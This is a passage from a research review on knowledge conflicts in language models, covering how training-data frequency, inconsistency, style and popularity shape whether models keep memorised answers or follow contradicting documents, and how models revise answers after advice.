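Skew, the last condition in the table, means that a few people appear very often and most appear rarely. Kim and colleagues used a distribution in which the second most frequent person appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The model could not reliably recall the details of rare people, so training on them maintained its ability to read details from the text. At the end of training, when a document contradicted what it had memorised, the model kept its memorised answers for the most frequent 5% of people and followed the document for the least frequent 5%. It followed the document even for some of the rare people whose details it could recall correctly without one.

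The model's resistance rose with its confidence only when the training text was both skewed and inconsistent. With skew alone, the model mostly followed the document at every level of confidence. Too much inconsistency made the model worse at using documents. At 10% inconsistency, the model trained on skewed text could answer only 57.4% of questions about new people from a document.

Kim and colleagues found the same sequence in real models. They compared saved versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Earlier versions favoured the prompt, and later ones relied more on memory. The shift was greatest in the largest model, which agrees with the effect of size that Yu and colleagues found.

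But a fairly short round of instruction tuning, a common kind of post-training, reversed the preference for memorised answers. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia kept its memorised answer in 86.8% of conflicts before tuning and 18.3% afterwards. For OLMo-7B, another open model, the figure fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. Tuning didn't change how often the facts appeared in the pretraining data, so frequency may help predict which answers a model is most likely to keep, but it can't predict how many it will keep. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes a related shift during training itself, in which informative context leads a model to rely on that context instead of storing the information in its weights.

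### When training texts disagree

The inconsistencies in these biographies were rare mistakes, but often many documents give one answer and many others give another. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) uses the term intra-memory conflict for contradictions that a model absorbed from its training data, and notes that they can make its answers uncertain and unstable.

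In the simplest case, models favor the answer that appears more often in their training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some runs the errors were random, and in others they all followed a single false rule. The main measure was the probability the model gave the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

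An 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0% against random errors, a modest preference for the truth. It scored 48.8% against the consistent false rule, and the small shortfall below 50% was due to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. When Krestnikov raised the false system's share of the solutions to 60%, the model favoured it in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Nothing in these training runs marked the consistent falsehood as false, so the outcome depended on frequency. One false rule of a different design did lose to the truth by a few points, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

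The style of the training text also affects which of two equally frequent answers a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people, gave each person two contradictory sets of details, and described each set in five texts, using a different style for each set. After further training on these texts, LLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons. The figure was 60.7% for newspapers over social media posts and 59.5% for correct spelling over poor spelling. The model showed little preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It still favored newspapers over novels when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it was not just matching styles.

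Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with other texts. They attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, most of the other texts agreed with the first group's details. The model then favoured that group on other people too, where each side had only one text. The model's preference for newspaper style disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal support from other texts, and reversed when the novels had nine times as much.

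A raw document count only roughly measures how much support a fact has, because mentions in sources that usually agree with others may support a fact more than the same number of mentions in sources that usually don't. The order of training texts might matter too. *Fresh in memory* (2025) finds that a model's internal activations reflect how recently it trained on a text, but leaves open what happens when an early text and a late one conflict.

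### Training on counterfactuals

If a few inconsistencies in training teach a model to rely on memorized facts, training on deliberate contradictions might teach it when to disregard them. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, using small models trained on a network of invented entities. The models first learned the individual links and how to combine two of them, much as a person who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is in France can infer that the tower is in France.

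The researchers then trained these models further on questions with a false premise. A real-world equivalent is to suppose that Paris is in Italy and ask which country the Eiffel Tower is in. The right answer is Italy, which requires the model to accept the premise while remembering that the tower is in Paris. In a third of the questions, the premise was irrelevant, such as supposing that New York is in Canada, and the model was meant to ignore it.

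The models soon learned to repeat whatever entity the premise named. This gives the right answer when the premise puts the Eiffel Tower in Italy, but it wrongly gives "Canada" when the premise is about New York. Accuracy on irrelevant premises stayed low throughout, even though they made up a third of the training examples. Training on counterfactuals had made the models rely too much on the prompt.

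Ordinary forgetting is an unlikely cause, because accuracy reached 100% in a control experiment where Yamin and colleagues trained the same models to write out the intermediate steps of questions with no false premise. Accuracy on the counterfactual questions was much higher when they mixed these questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, approaching 100% on even the hardest type. It reached that level sooner when a special token marked the questions as counterfactual.

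Yamin and colleagues saw the opposite failure in commercial models, which did little better than chance when a premise contradicted facts they had learned. They attribute this to post-training that rewards agreement with known facts. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the result for Pythia and OLMo, where instruction tuning made models follow the prompt more. Different post-training data may explain the discrepancy. When Kim and colleagues gave their own small models a second round of training on invented biographies, consistent text made the models rely more on the document, and inconsistent text made them rely more on memory. Neither study tested whether a similar effect explains the commercial models' behavior.

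### What else changes with frequency

The experiments on false capitals and on Wikipedia compare facts that differ in more than frequency. France appears more often than Micronesia, but texts also describe it in more ways and connect it to more people and events. Any of these differences might make France's capital harder to override.

Variety alone in how a fact is presented has a large effect on learning. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching new facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. One group of models saw the same statement repeatedly, and the other saw restatements, questions and implications. In the first group, accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, a sign that the models had learned the facts only loosely. In the second group, the gap was 3 to 4 points.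 Even when two facts appear equally often in the training data, a model probably doesn't resist revising them equally if one appears in copies of a single sentence and the other in many different passages.

How well a model knows a fact after a given number of mentions also depends on the rest of the training text, both before and after those mentions. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies. The models first learned general patterns, such as which universities were common, and then went through a long plateau in which they learned almost nothing about individuals. The plateau lasted longer when the text described more people and was shorter when a few people appeared very often. When the researchers later trained the models on new people, the models' memories of the old ones quickly deteriorated.

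The experiments with searchable or invented data are also limited by model size. The largest models had about 8 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. Before post-training, larger models favour their memorised answers more, but post-training can reverse that preference, so the trend may not hold for today's leading models.

Inserting invented facts into an otherwise realistic training run is the best way to separate the effect of frequency from the effects of everything that accompanies it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes such a run with a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Throughout training, an algorithm adjusted how many paraphrases of a text it added so that the probability of the new facts rose at a planned rate. The model needed roughly 0.003% of its training data to learn the facts in one text robustly. The experiment measured only learning, but a similar one could make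 a model equally confident in two facts mentioned different numbers of times, then contradict both to test whether the model keeps believing the more frequent one longer. None of the studies described here has made that comparison.

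## Tests with a contradicting document in the prompt

Experiments on commercial models use popularity or model confidence in place of corpus counts. The standard test puts a document with a false answer in the prompt and records how often the model repeats that answer. This resembles ordinary use because many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers.

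### Stubborn models and receptive ones

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether models follow such documents. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer to a question in a passage with another name of the same type. One altered passage said that the United States had declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in April 1917. They tested versions of the language model T5 that they had further trained to answer questions from a passage, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original text. The version trained on search queries still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the version trained on questions about news articles up to 75%. Larger versions, up to 11 billion parameters, kept the original answer more often.

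The further training may have taught these models to ignore the passage. Each training question came with a single passage, chosen by search software, that might not contain the answer. Longpre and colleagues list the quality of these passages among the factors that affect how much models rely on memory. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models trained with many passages per question gave memorised answers less than 3.6% of the time on the same collection of search queries.

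Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, without further training. They asked each model for an answer and supporting background, then had ChatGPT write a passage supporting a different answer. One passage presents Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a government website and a royal palace as evidence. They dropped questions where a model changed its answer even after reading its own supporting background, so the remaining answers were fairly firm.

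The models usually switched to the answer in the fluent passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) puts the rate at about 96%. But when Xie and colleagues only swapped names, as Longpre and colleagues had done, the models tended to keep their original answers. A passage with swapped names often still contains evidence for the original answer. For example, one calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from the passages they used.

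When Xie and colleagues showed a model two passages, one supporting its answer and one contradicting it, the model tended to keep its answer. They call this confirmation bias. It could also be sound reasoning, because under Bayes' rule, equally strong evidence for and against an answer leaves the model's prior unchanged.

Newer models rarely seem to give a remembered answer when a document contradicts it. Their memory seems more often to interfere with how they read the document. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% on the real articles to 92.3% on the invented ones. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed,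 but only 1.0–3.2% of their errors on these questions repeated the real-world answer. Accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced about half of the names and numbers, leaving familiar names next to altered facts.

Tests with artificial conflicts may also overstate how often models reject contradicting documents in practice. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, models reject documents from real searches less often than documents that researchers construct.

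### Confidence and the size of the error

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested whether a model's confidence in its answer predicts whether a document can override it. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer, and then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names such as Bob Green to Rob Greene or the absurd Blob Lawnface.

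The study tested six leading models of the time, all since superseded. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. When only the document was right, the six models kept their own wrong answer 4–7% of the time. The models therefore distinguished to some extent between true and false documents, perhaps because they were less confident when they were wrong. They also followed a document less often the further its answer was from their own.

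For the models whose token probabilities are available, Wu and colleagues measured how the probability of a model's original answer, given without a document, related to how often it switched to the document's answer. In every subject area, models switched less often when the original answer had a higher probability, but they still often switched when that probability was very high. Wu and colleagues sorted the answers into ten probability bands and fitted a straight line for each subject area. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, a model switches from an answer with a probability of 90% 18 percentage points less often than from an answer with a probability of 50%. At the shallowest, the difference is only 4 points.

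The models did not make full use of their confidence. Wu and colleagues took the answers given with and without the document, ranked each one's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, and chose the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the system kept a wrong answer despite a correct document more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

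### Popularity before and after the model has answered

Jeripity Venkata ran the largest recent test of popularity's effect, using 450 PopQA questions split by popularity into three equal tiers. Subjects had 27 to 373 monthly Wikipedia page views in the bottom tier and 2,893 to 492,490 in the top tier. The false document was a single confident sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. In one condition, this sentence came directly before the question. In another, the model first answered the question, and the user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the sentence and asked again. The second condition is an example of prior commitment, in which the model answers before seeing the contradicting evidence.

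Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99.1% of the time when it was given the document alone and 85.1% of the time after it had answered. For GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%. The table shows how often each model followed the document for the least- and most-viewed subjects.

| Model | Document alone, least viewed | Document alone, most viewed | After answering, least viewed | After answering, most viewed |
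|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

After they had answered, four of the five models followed the contradicting document much less often for popular subjects. Gemini's rate barely changed, and the statistical significance of its popularity effect depends on how the analysis treats answers that match neither source.

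A third condition put everything in one message, which quoted the model's earlier answer after the words "You said". GPT-5.5 then followed the document 98.2% of the time, about as often as with the document alone. An earlier answer affected the three commercial models much less when it was quoted to them than when they had given it in a previous turn.

Without a document, the models' accuracy ranged from 40% for DeepSeek to 62% for GPT-5.5, so following the document often meant replacing one wrong answer with another. In the single-message condition, Llama followed the document on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

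### What the popularity coefficient means

Jeripity Venkata also estimated the effect of popularity without dividing the subjects into tiers. For each model, a logistic regression predicted whether it followed the document after answering:

log-odds of following = constant + β × log(page views + 1)

The estimates of β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50, and Claude's was −0.39. If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in page views multiplies Claude's odds of following the document by e^(−0.39 × ln 10), or about 0.4. If Claude followed the document 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) for a subject with 100 monthly views, it would follow it about 89% of the time (7.7 to 1) at 1,000 views and 76% of the time (3.1 to 1) at 10,000.

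The results by tier confirm that the logarithm is natural. Claude's log-odds of following the document fell by about 2.1 from the bottom tier to the top. At 0.39 per unit, that is a difference of 5.3 units. With natural logarithms, this means a factor of about 200 in page views, which is plausible for these tiers. With base-10 logarithms, it would mean a factor of about 200,000, but the most viewed subject in the whole sample had only about 18,000 times as many views as the least viewed.

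A second regression pooled all five models and gave a coefficient of −0.92. Pooling should give roughly the average of the separate effects, which is −0.40 when weighted by precision. The larger number is most likely the same popularity effect in different units. The pooled regression probably used base-10 logarithms, since multiplying −0.40 by 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, gives −0.92. Measuring popularity in standard deviations could have a similar effect, and Jeripity Venkata does not state the scale. The pooled regression also included how often people had edited each subject's entry in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, but that can't explain the gap because edits were almost uncorrelated with page views.

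### When the false answer is implausible

Llama was the only model with a clear popularity effect when shown only the document. Jeripity Venkata examined the 60 questions on which Llama resisted the document and found that it had originally answered most of them correctly. But some of the documents' false answers were historically impossible. One document named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, who died in 1963, as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008.

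Such answers could create a popularity effect even if models held all facts equally firmly. A model that has learned a lot about a famous series can rule out a director who died decades before it began. The model may not have learned when an obscure film came out, which would leave it no basis for rejecting the same director. Popularity would then increase resistance by helping the model recognise a bad alternative, as well as by strengthening its memory of the right answer. The false capitals that Yu and colleagues tested raised a similar problem, since models accepted some cities more readily than others.

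When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions, the popularity effect after prior commitment became weaker but remained statistically significant. This test is severe because it discards cases where the model resisted, including questions it could already answer correctly. A better test would use false answers to which the model assigns equal probability before it sees the document. ClashEval has the same weakness, since a model that is confident about the usual dose of a drug is also more likely to recognise an absurd one.

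### Why a lone document can hide the effect

Wu and colleagues found that confidence mattered with a lone document, while four of the five models Jeripity Venkata tested showed almost no popularity effect in that condition. Jeripity Venkata proposes that the two conditions are different "regimes". In this account, the document's quality matters most when it appears alone, and the strength of the memory becomes important only when the model's own answer is also present.

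A simpler explanation is that the models followed the lone document so often that any effect of popularity would be hard to detect. When Claude had already answered, its odds of following the document were one-eighth as high for the most viewed subjects as for the least viewed. With the document alone, Claude followed it for 98.7% of the most viewed subjects. If popularity had the same eightfold effect there, Claude would follow the document for 99.8% of the least viewed subjects, which is less than one refusal in 150 questions. Claude refused none, so the data are consistent with an effect of the same size.

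For both models that resisted more often, the odds of following the document were lower for the most viewed subjects than for the least viewed, whether or not the model had already answered. DeepSeek's odds fell by a factor of 2.3 with the document alone and 2.4 after it had answered, and Llama's fell by factors of 6.9 and 4.7. DeepSeek's first figure is imprecise because it depends on only 4 failures to follow in one tier and 9 in the other. Still, the comparison suggests that answering first mostly lowers the overall rate of following, and that popularity matters about as much either way. This is close to what the constant-shift model would predict if the document has less influence once the language model has answered.

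In ClashEval, by contrast, models adopted 31–63% of the wrong answers, which left plenty of room for differences to appear. Its documents were altered articles, some with absurd values. Unlike a single confident sentence, many of these articles probably still contained clues to the truth.

The two studies also differ because Wu and colleagues measured the model's confidence in the particular answer, while page views measure only the subject's popularity. A model can know a lot about a famous politician without knowing who their father was. Even without the ceiling, page views should therefore predict resistance less well than confidence does. Nobody has measured both on the same questions with a document weak enough that models reject it about half the time.

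### Frequency against changeability

If people often revise a fact, its versions may all appear in the training data. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, tested whether this makes a model's answer easier to override. They compared 2,500 questions about fixed facts with 2,495 about facts that people had edited more than once in Wikidata, and added 694 questions about disputed facts. They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters, first without a document and then with a Wikipedia passage in which they had replaced the answer.

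Llama 2 switched to the document's answer for 78% of fixed facts but only 61% of changeable ones, and the other two models showed similar gaps. This is the opposite of what one might expect, since competing versions of a fact could leave a model less certain and so easier to persuade.

Marjanović and colleagues then examined what predicted persuasion among the changeable facts. They sampled ten answers with the document and ten without, and measured how far the document shifted the model's probabilities. For Llama 2, this shift had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits and 0.10 with the subject's popularity. The model was therefore slightly easier to persuade about popular subjects, although Jeripity Venkata cites the popularity correlation as negative. The correlation was 0.003 for semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty by grouping sampled answers by meaning and is higher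 when the probability is spread over more groups.

The number of edits was therefore the best of the three predictors, but its correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation. When the researchers considered all the predictors together, the popularity of the *answer* also reduced persuasion. Its coefficient was −0.05 for Llama 2, compared with −0.08 for edits. For Mistral, its coefficient was slightly larger than that for edits.

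The near-zero result for semantic entropy may differ from ClashEval's, where confidence mattered, because these models rarely knew the answers. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) corrected an error in the original scoring code and found that without a document, the three models correctly answered only 12–18% of the questions about changeable facts. When a model is guessing, the variation in its guesses is a poor measure of how firmly it holds a belief.

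The replacement answers may also have differed between the two groups. Before they read any document, the models gave the replacement answer a lower probability for changeable facts than for fixed ones. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that changeable facts take more effort to update. But a document with the same influence would also change the model's answer less often if the replacement answer started with a lower probability, whether or not the fact had ever changed.

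Fierro and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 with *MULAN*, a benchmark that sorts facts by whether facts of that type can change over time. Their prompts began "Imagine that", stated a false fact and asked the model to complete the same sentence. Models gave the false answer more often for changeable facts. Such a prompt partly tests whether the model will go along with a supposition, which it could do without revising a belief.

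Dey and colleagues reproduced both results, then tested each study's method on the other's questions. With MULAN's method, Llama 2's chat version accepted the new answer for 52% of MULAN's changeable facts and 39% of its fixed ones. On DynamicQA's questions, it did so for 27% of changeable facts and 44% of fixed ones, so changing the questions was enough to reverse the result. The result also varied with model size. Of three Gemma 3 models tested on MULAN, only the 4-billion-parameter one accepted new answers more often for changeable facts.

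DynamicQA's use of edit counts to measure change is also doubtful. Of its 2,495 changeable facts, 1,369 had an edit count of two, and Dey and colleagues point out that such edits may be corrections or synonyms. For example, a film's director does not normally change after its release, even if people edit the entry many times. The models were also slightly more confident about DynamicQA's changeable facts than about its fixed ones, which might explain some of the extra resistance, although the differences were only one to four percentage points. On MULAN, the models were less confident about changeable facts. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether a document reliably resolves conflicts over facts that change.

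Jeripity Venkata found that popularity predicted resistance on the 450 PopQA questions, but the number of edits did not. The suggested reason for the difference from DynamicQA is that DynamicQA has more facts that really change, such as who is prime minister. But Marjanović and colleagues also took their fixed and changeable facts from PopQA, so the difference in subject matter is smaller than this implies. They also counted edits to the particular fact, whereas Jeripity Venkata counted every edit to the subject's entry. Rand Paul's entry could be edited hundreds of times without any change to his father's name, so counting edits to the whole entry is a poor test of whether a fact's changeability matters.

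### Telling the model which source to use

The wording of the task can matter more than popularity. Jeripity Venkata gave the five models 100 of the PopQA questions with the same false documents and two different instructions. When told to answer only from the document, every model followed it essentially every time. When told to answer from their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the models followed it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek) of the time. Changing the instruction changed that rate by 29 to 94 percentage points, while the largest gap between popularity tiers after prior commitment was 31 points.

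With no instruction, Claude followed a lone document 99% of the time. When told to use its own knowledge, it followed the document only 8% of the time. In many of the cases without the instruction, Claude may therefore have been reporting what the document stated rather than revising a belief. A question that follows a document is ambiguous, and a reader may give the document's answer because they assume the user wants it. The comparison is imperfect because the warning about errors is also evidence that the document is unreliable, which would lead a rational reader to give it less weight.

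When told to use its own knowledge, Llama still followed the document more often for less popular subjects, at 56% for the least viewed and 27% for the most viewed. When it was told to use only the document, there was almost no variation for popularity to explain. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern for confidence when they varied the prompt for GPT-4. The model followed documents less often overall under a prompt that allowed it to use its judgement than under a strict one, and its use of them fell more steeply as its confidence rose.

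Instructions work less well against a persuasive passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first found answers that a model gave consistently across several wordings of a question while rejecting the alternative. They then wrote or selected passages that contradicted these answers, some more plausible than others. If a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might give the planet's gravity as the cause, and an implausible one might give a dance party.

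When GPT-5.2 was told to rely on its own knowledge, it gave its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. It did not fully follow the opposite instruction either: when told to answer only from the passage, it was about 31 points less accurate with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its original answer. Contradictions made little difference when the task was just to copy out the relevant sentence.

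These failures are much larger than those Jeripity Venkata found in commercial models, possibly because the materials differed. Sun and colleagues used questions for which sources support more than one answer, and their plausible passages gave good reasons for the alternative, whereas Jeripity Venkata's single sentence about a film director gave none. A model that changes its answer in response to a good argument may then give the new answer as its own, even when told to ignore the passage. Repeating a plausible passage several times also increased the models' reliance on it, about as much as adding an explanation did, although the repetition contained no new information.

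## Experiments in which a model receives advice after answering

Jeripity Venkata found that most models follow a false document less often once they have answered the question themselves. This resistance could come from the fact stored in the model's weights or from seeing its earlier answer, since the software normally feeds the whole conversation back to the model before each reply. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, separated these explanations by deleting the model's first answer from the conversation in half of their tests. Deleting the answer leaves the model with no record of it, whereas a person would still remember replying.

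### The two-turn design

Most of the tests used Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The first prompt asked for a city's latitude and gave two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the right one, which kept the model's accuracy at about 75%.

The researchers read the model's confidence from its logits, the raw scores that it converts into token probabilities. They took the logits for "a" and "b" right after the words "My answer is:". The resulting probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the logits by 3.3, the number that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions. This turns a raw probability of 99.9% into a confidence of 89%.

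The second prompt described another language model, the adviser, with a stated accuracy of between 50% (guessing) and 100%. The adviser disagreed with the model's first answer, agreed with it, or gave no answer. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could make it disagree whenever they wanted. The prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and then asked for a final answer. The three kinds of advice, six accuracy levels and two ways of displaying the first answer made 36 versions of the prompt, and the model answered 2,000 questions with each.

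When the first answer was hidden and the model received no advice, its final confidence was almost exactly the value given by Bayes' rule, so asking the question twice did not itself distort the model's confidence. Any changes of answer in that condition came from random sampling and small differences in wording.

### What seeing its own answer does

Across all kinds of advice, the model switched to the other option on average 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When the model could see its first answer, it switched only when the adviser disagreed.

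Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21, whereas a Bayesian's confidence would not have changed. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to think better of an option after choosing it.

To check whether the model was just copying its earlier answer without considering the question again, the researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own right answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question. The test doesn't rule out some copying, since the model kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

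The model switches answers less often when it can see its earlier answer, but little of this effect arises because text in the prompt outweighs what the model recalls from its weights. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model could read both its earlier answer and the evidence. It switched 17.2% of the time with its answer shown and 33.2% with it hidden. That gap of 16 percentage points is close to the 19 points for real cities.

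The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. The switching rate was 33.2% with the answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. But their prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which could also explain why the answer had less influence.

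Other work supports the idea that models treat an answer differently when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. For GPT-5.2, it reports a difference of 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on how the prompt asked for the confidence. The size of such biases may depend heavily on the set-up, as Zhuang et al. (2025) found in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* that a choice-supportive bias varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and might be weaker in larger models.

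Ownership could also explain why quoting an earlier answer in the user's message did little to keep the commercial models in Jeripity Venkata's tests from changing it. A model may treat an answer as its own only if the answer appears in the model's own turn.

### The confidence threshold

To see how initial confidence affects switching, Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's first answer from it and gave it opposing advice on 10,000 questions at each of three stated levels of advice accuracy. They left out higher levels because the model almost always switched at those. At each of the three levels, the model usually switched if its initial confidence was below a threshold and usually kept its answer otherwise.

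A Bayesian switches only when the adviser is more likely to be right than its own first answer, so its confidence threshold for switching equals the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's thresholds were much higher. The last two columns of the table give both thresholds in log-odds, which is how much the log-odds of an answer at the threshold would have to fall to bring its probability down to 50%.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayesian threshold | Gemma's threshold | Push under Bayes' rule | Push implied by Gemma's threshold |
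|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Suppose the model is 90% confident in its answer, which is odds of 9 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The adviser is 7/3 times as likely to disagree if the answer is wrong as if it is right. A Bayesian would therefore lower the odds to about 3.9 to 1, a probability of 79%, and keep the answer. Gemma usually switched, because 90% is below its threshold of 96%. If the disagreement divided the odds by the same factor here as at the threshold, Gemma's confidence fell to about 27%.

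The first row of the table is more surprising, because an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question does no better than chance. Its disagreement should have no effect, but Gemma 3 12B switched its answer more often than not unless the model's confidence was above 0.77. The dog had a similar influence in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Their models responded too little to a source's stated accuracy, whereas Gemma responded too much. Raising the accuracy from 50% to 70% should have added 0.8 to the push, but it added about 2. The sizes of the pushes in the two studies can't be compared directly because only Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the log-odds.

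They describe the fall in switching at the threshold as cliff-like and fitted it with

P(switch) = a / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

where x is the initial confidence, a is the highest switching rate, c is the midpoint of the fall and b sets its steepness. This curve explained 96% of the variation and a straight line only 69%. The fitted values of b ranged from −11.8 to −18.5. At −15, switching falls from 82% to 18% of its maximum as confidence rises by 0.2, so the cliff has a noticeable slope.

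Kumaran and colleagues infer that the language model is extremely sensitive to contrary advice below the threshold and abruptly becomes resistant above it. But the threshold alone is not evidence that the language model gives advice less weight when it is confident. The constant-shift model also predicts a threshold, because a push of fixed size flips only the answers that start below a certain confidence. Rescaling the logits makes the change look even sharper, because the language model draws its answers from the raw probabilities. It picks an option with a rescaled confidence of 60% about 79% of the time.

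### Opposing and supporting advice

Kumaran and colleagues also divided each change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule requires. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as the rule requires, and supporting advice 1.095 times as far. With the first answer shown, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after they subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing that answer.

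A model with confirmation bias would instead give too much weight to advice that agrees with it. The results also count against simple sycophancy, in which a model gives too much weight to any advice. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have trained the model to defer to objections, but they did not compare it with a model without this training.

Part of the asymmetry comes from measuring changes in probability instead of log-odds, which makes equal overweighting of opposing and supporting advice look unequal. Suppose the earlier model with 90% confidence gives an adviser with 70% accuracy a weight of 3.2 instead of 0.8, whether the adviser agrees or disagrees. Opposing advice then lowers its confidence by 63 percentage points, about six times the Bayesian change. Supporting advice raises it by less than 10 points, under twice the Bayesian change,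 because confidence can't go above 100%.

Part of the asymmetry between opposing and supporting advice may still be real. In a later test with four-option questions, a regression on a log-odds scale gave opposing advice a weight of 3.13 and supporting advice a weight of 1.66 when the first answer was hidden. However, the formula rescales the two kinds of advice differently, so these weights are not strictly comparable either.

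That regression predicted the model's final confidence from its initial confidence, the advice and whether the model could see its first answer. Kumaran and colleagues fitted it on factual questions and then applied it to school maths problems, where it also closely matched the model's behaviour. The two biases are therefore not limited to questions about latitude.

### How far the results extend

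The researchers repeated the latitude test on three other models, with fewer questions. GPT-4o and o1-preview got a harder version because GPT-4o answered 93% of the original questions correctly.

| Model | Switched, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer shown | Size of update relative to Bayes, opposing advice | Size of update relative to Bayes, supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.095 |
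| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measurable | not measurable |

The switching rates are for opposing advice, and the ratios are for tests with the first answer hidden. OpenAI does not release logits for o1-preview, so the comparison could not include its confidence. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, could not use the advice sensibly, switching more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

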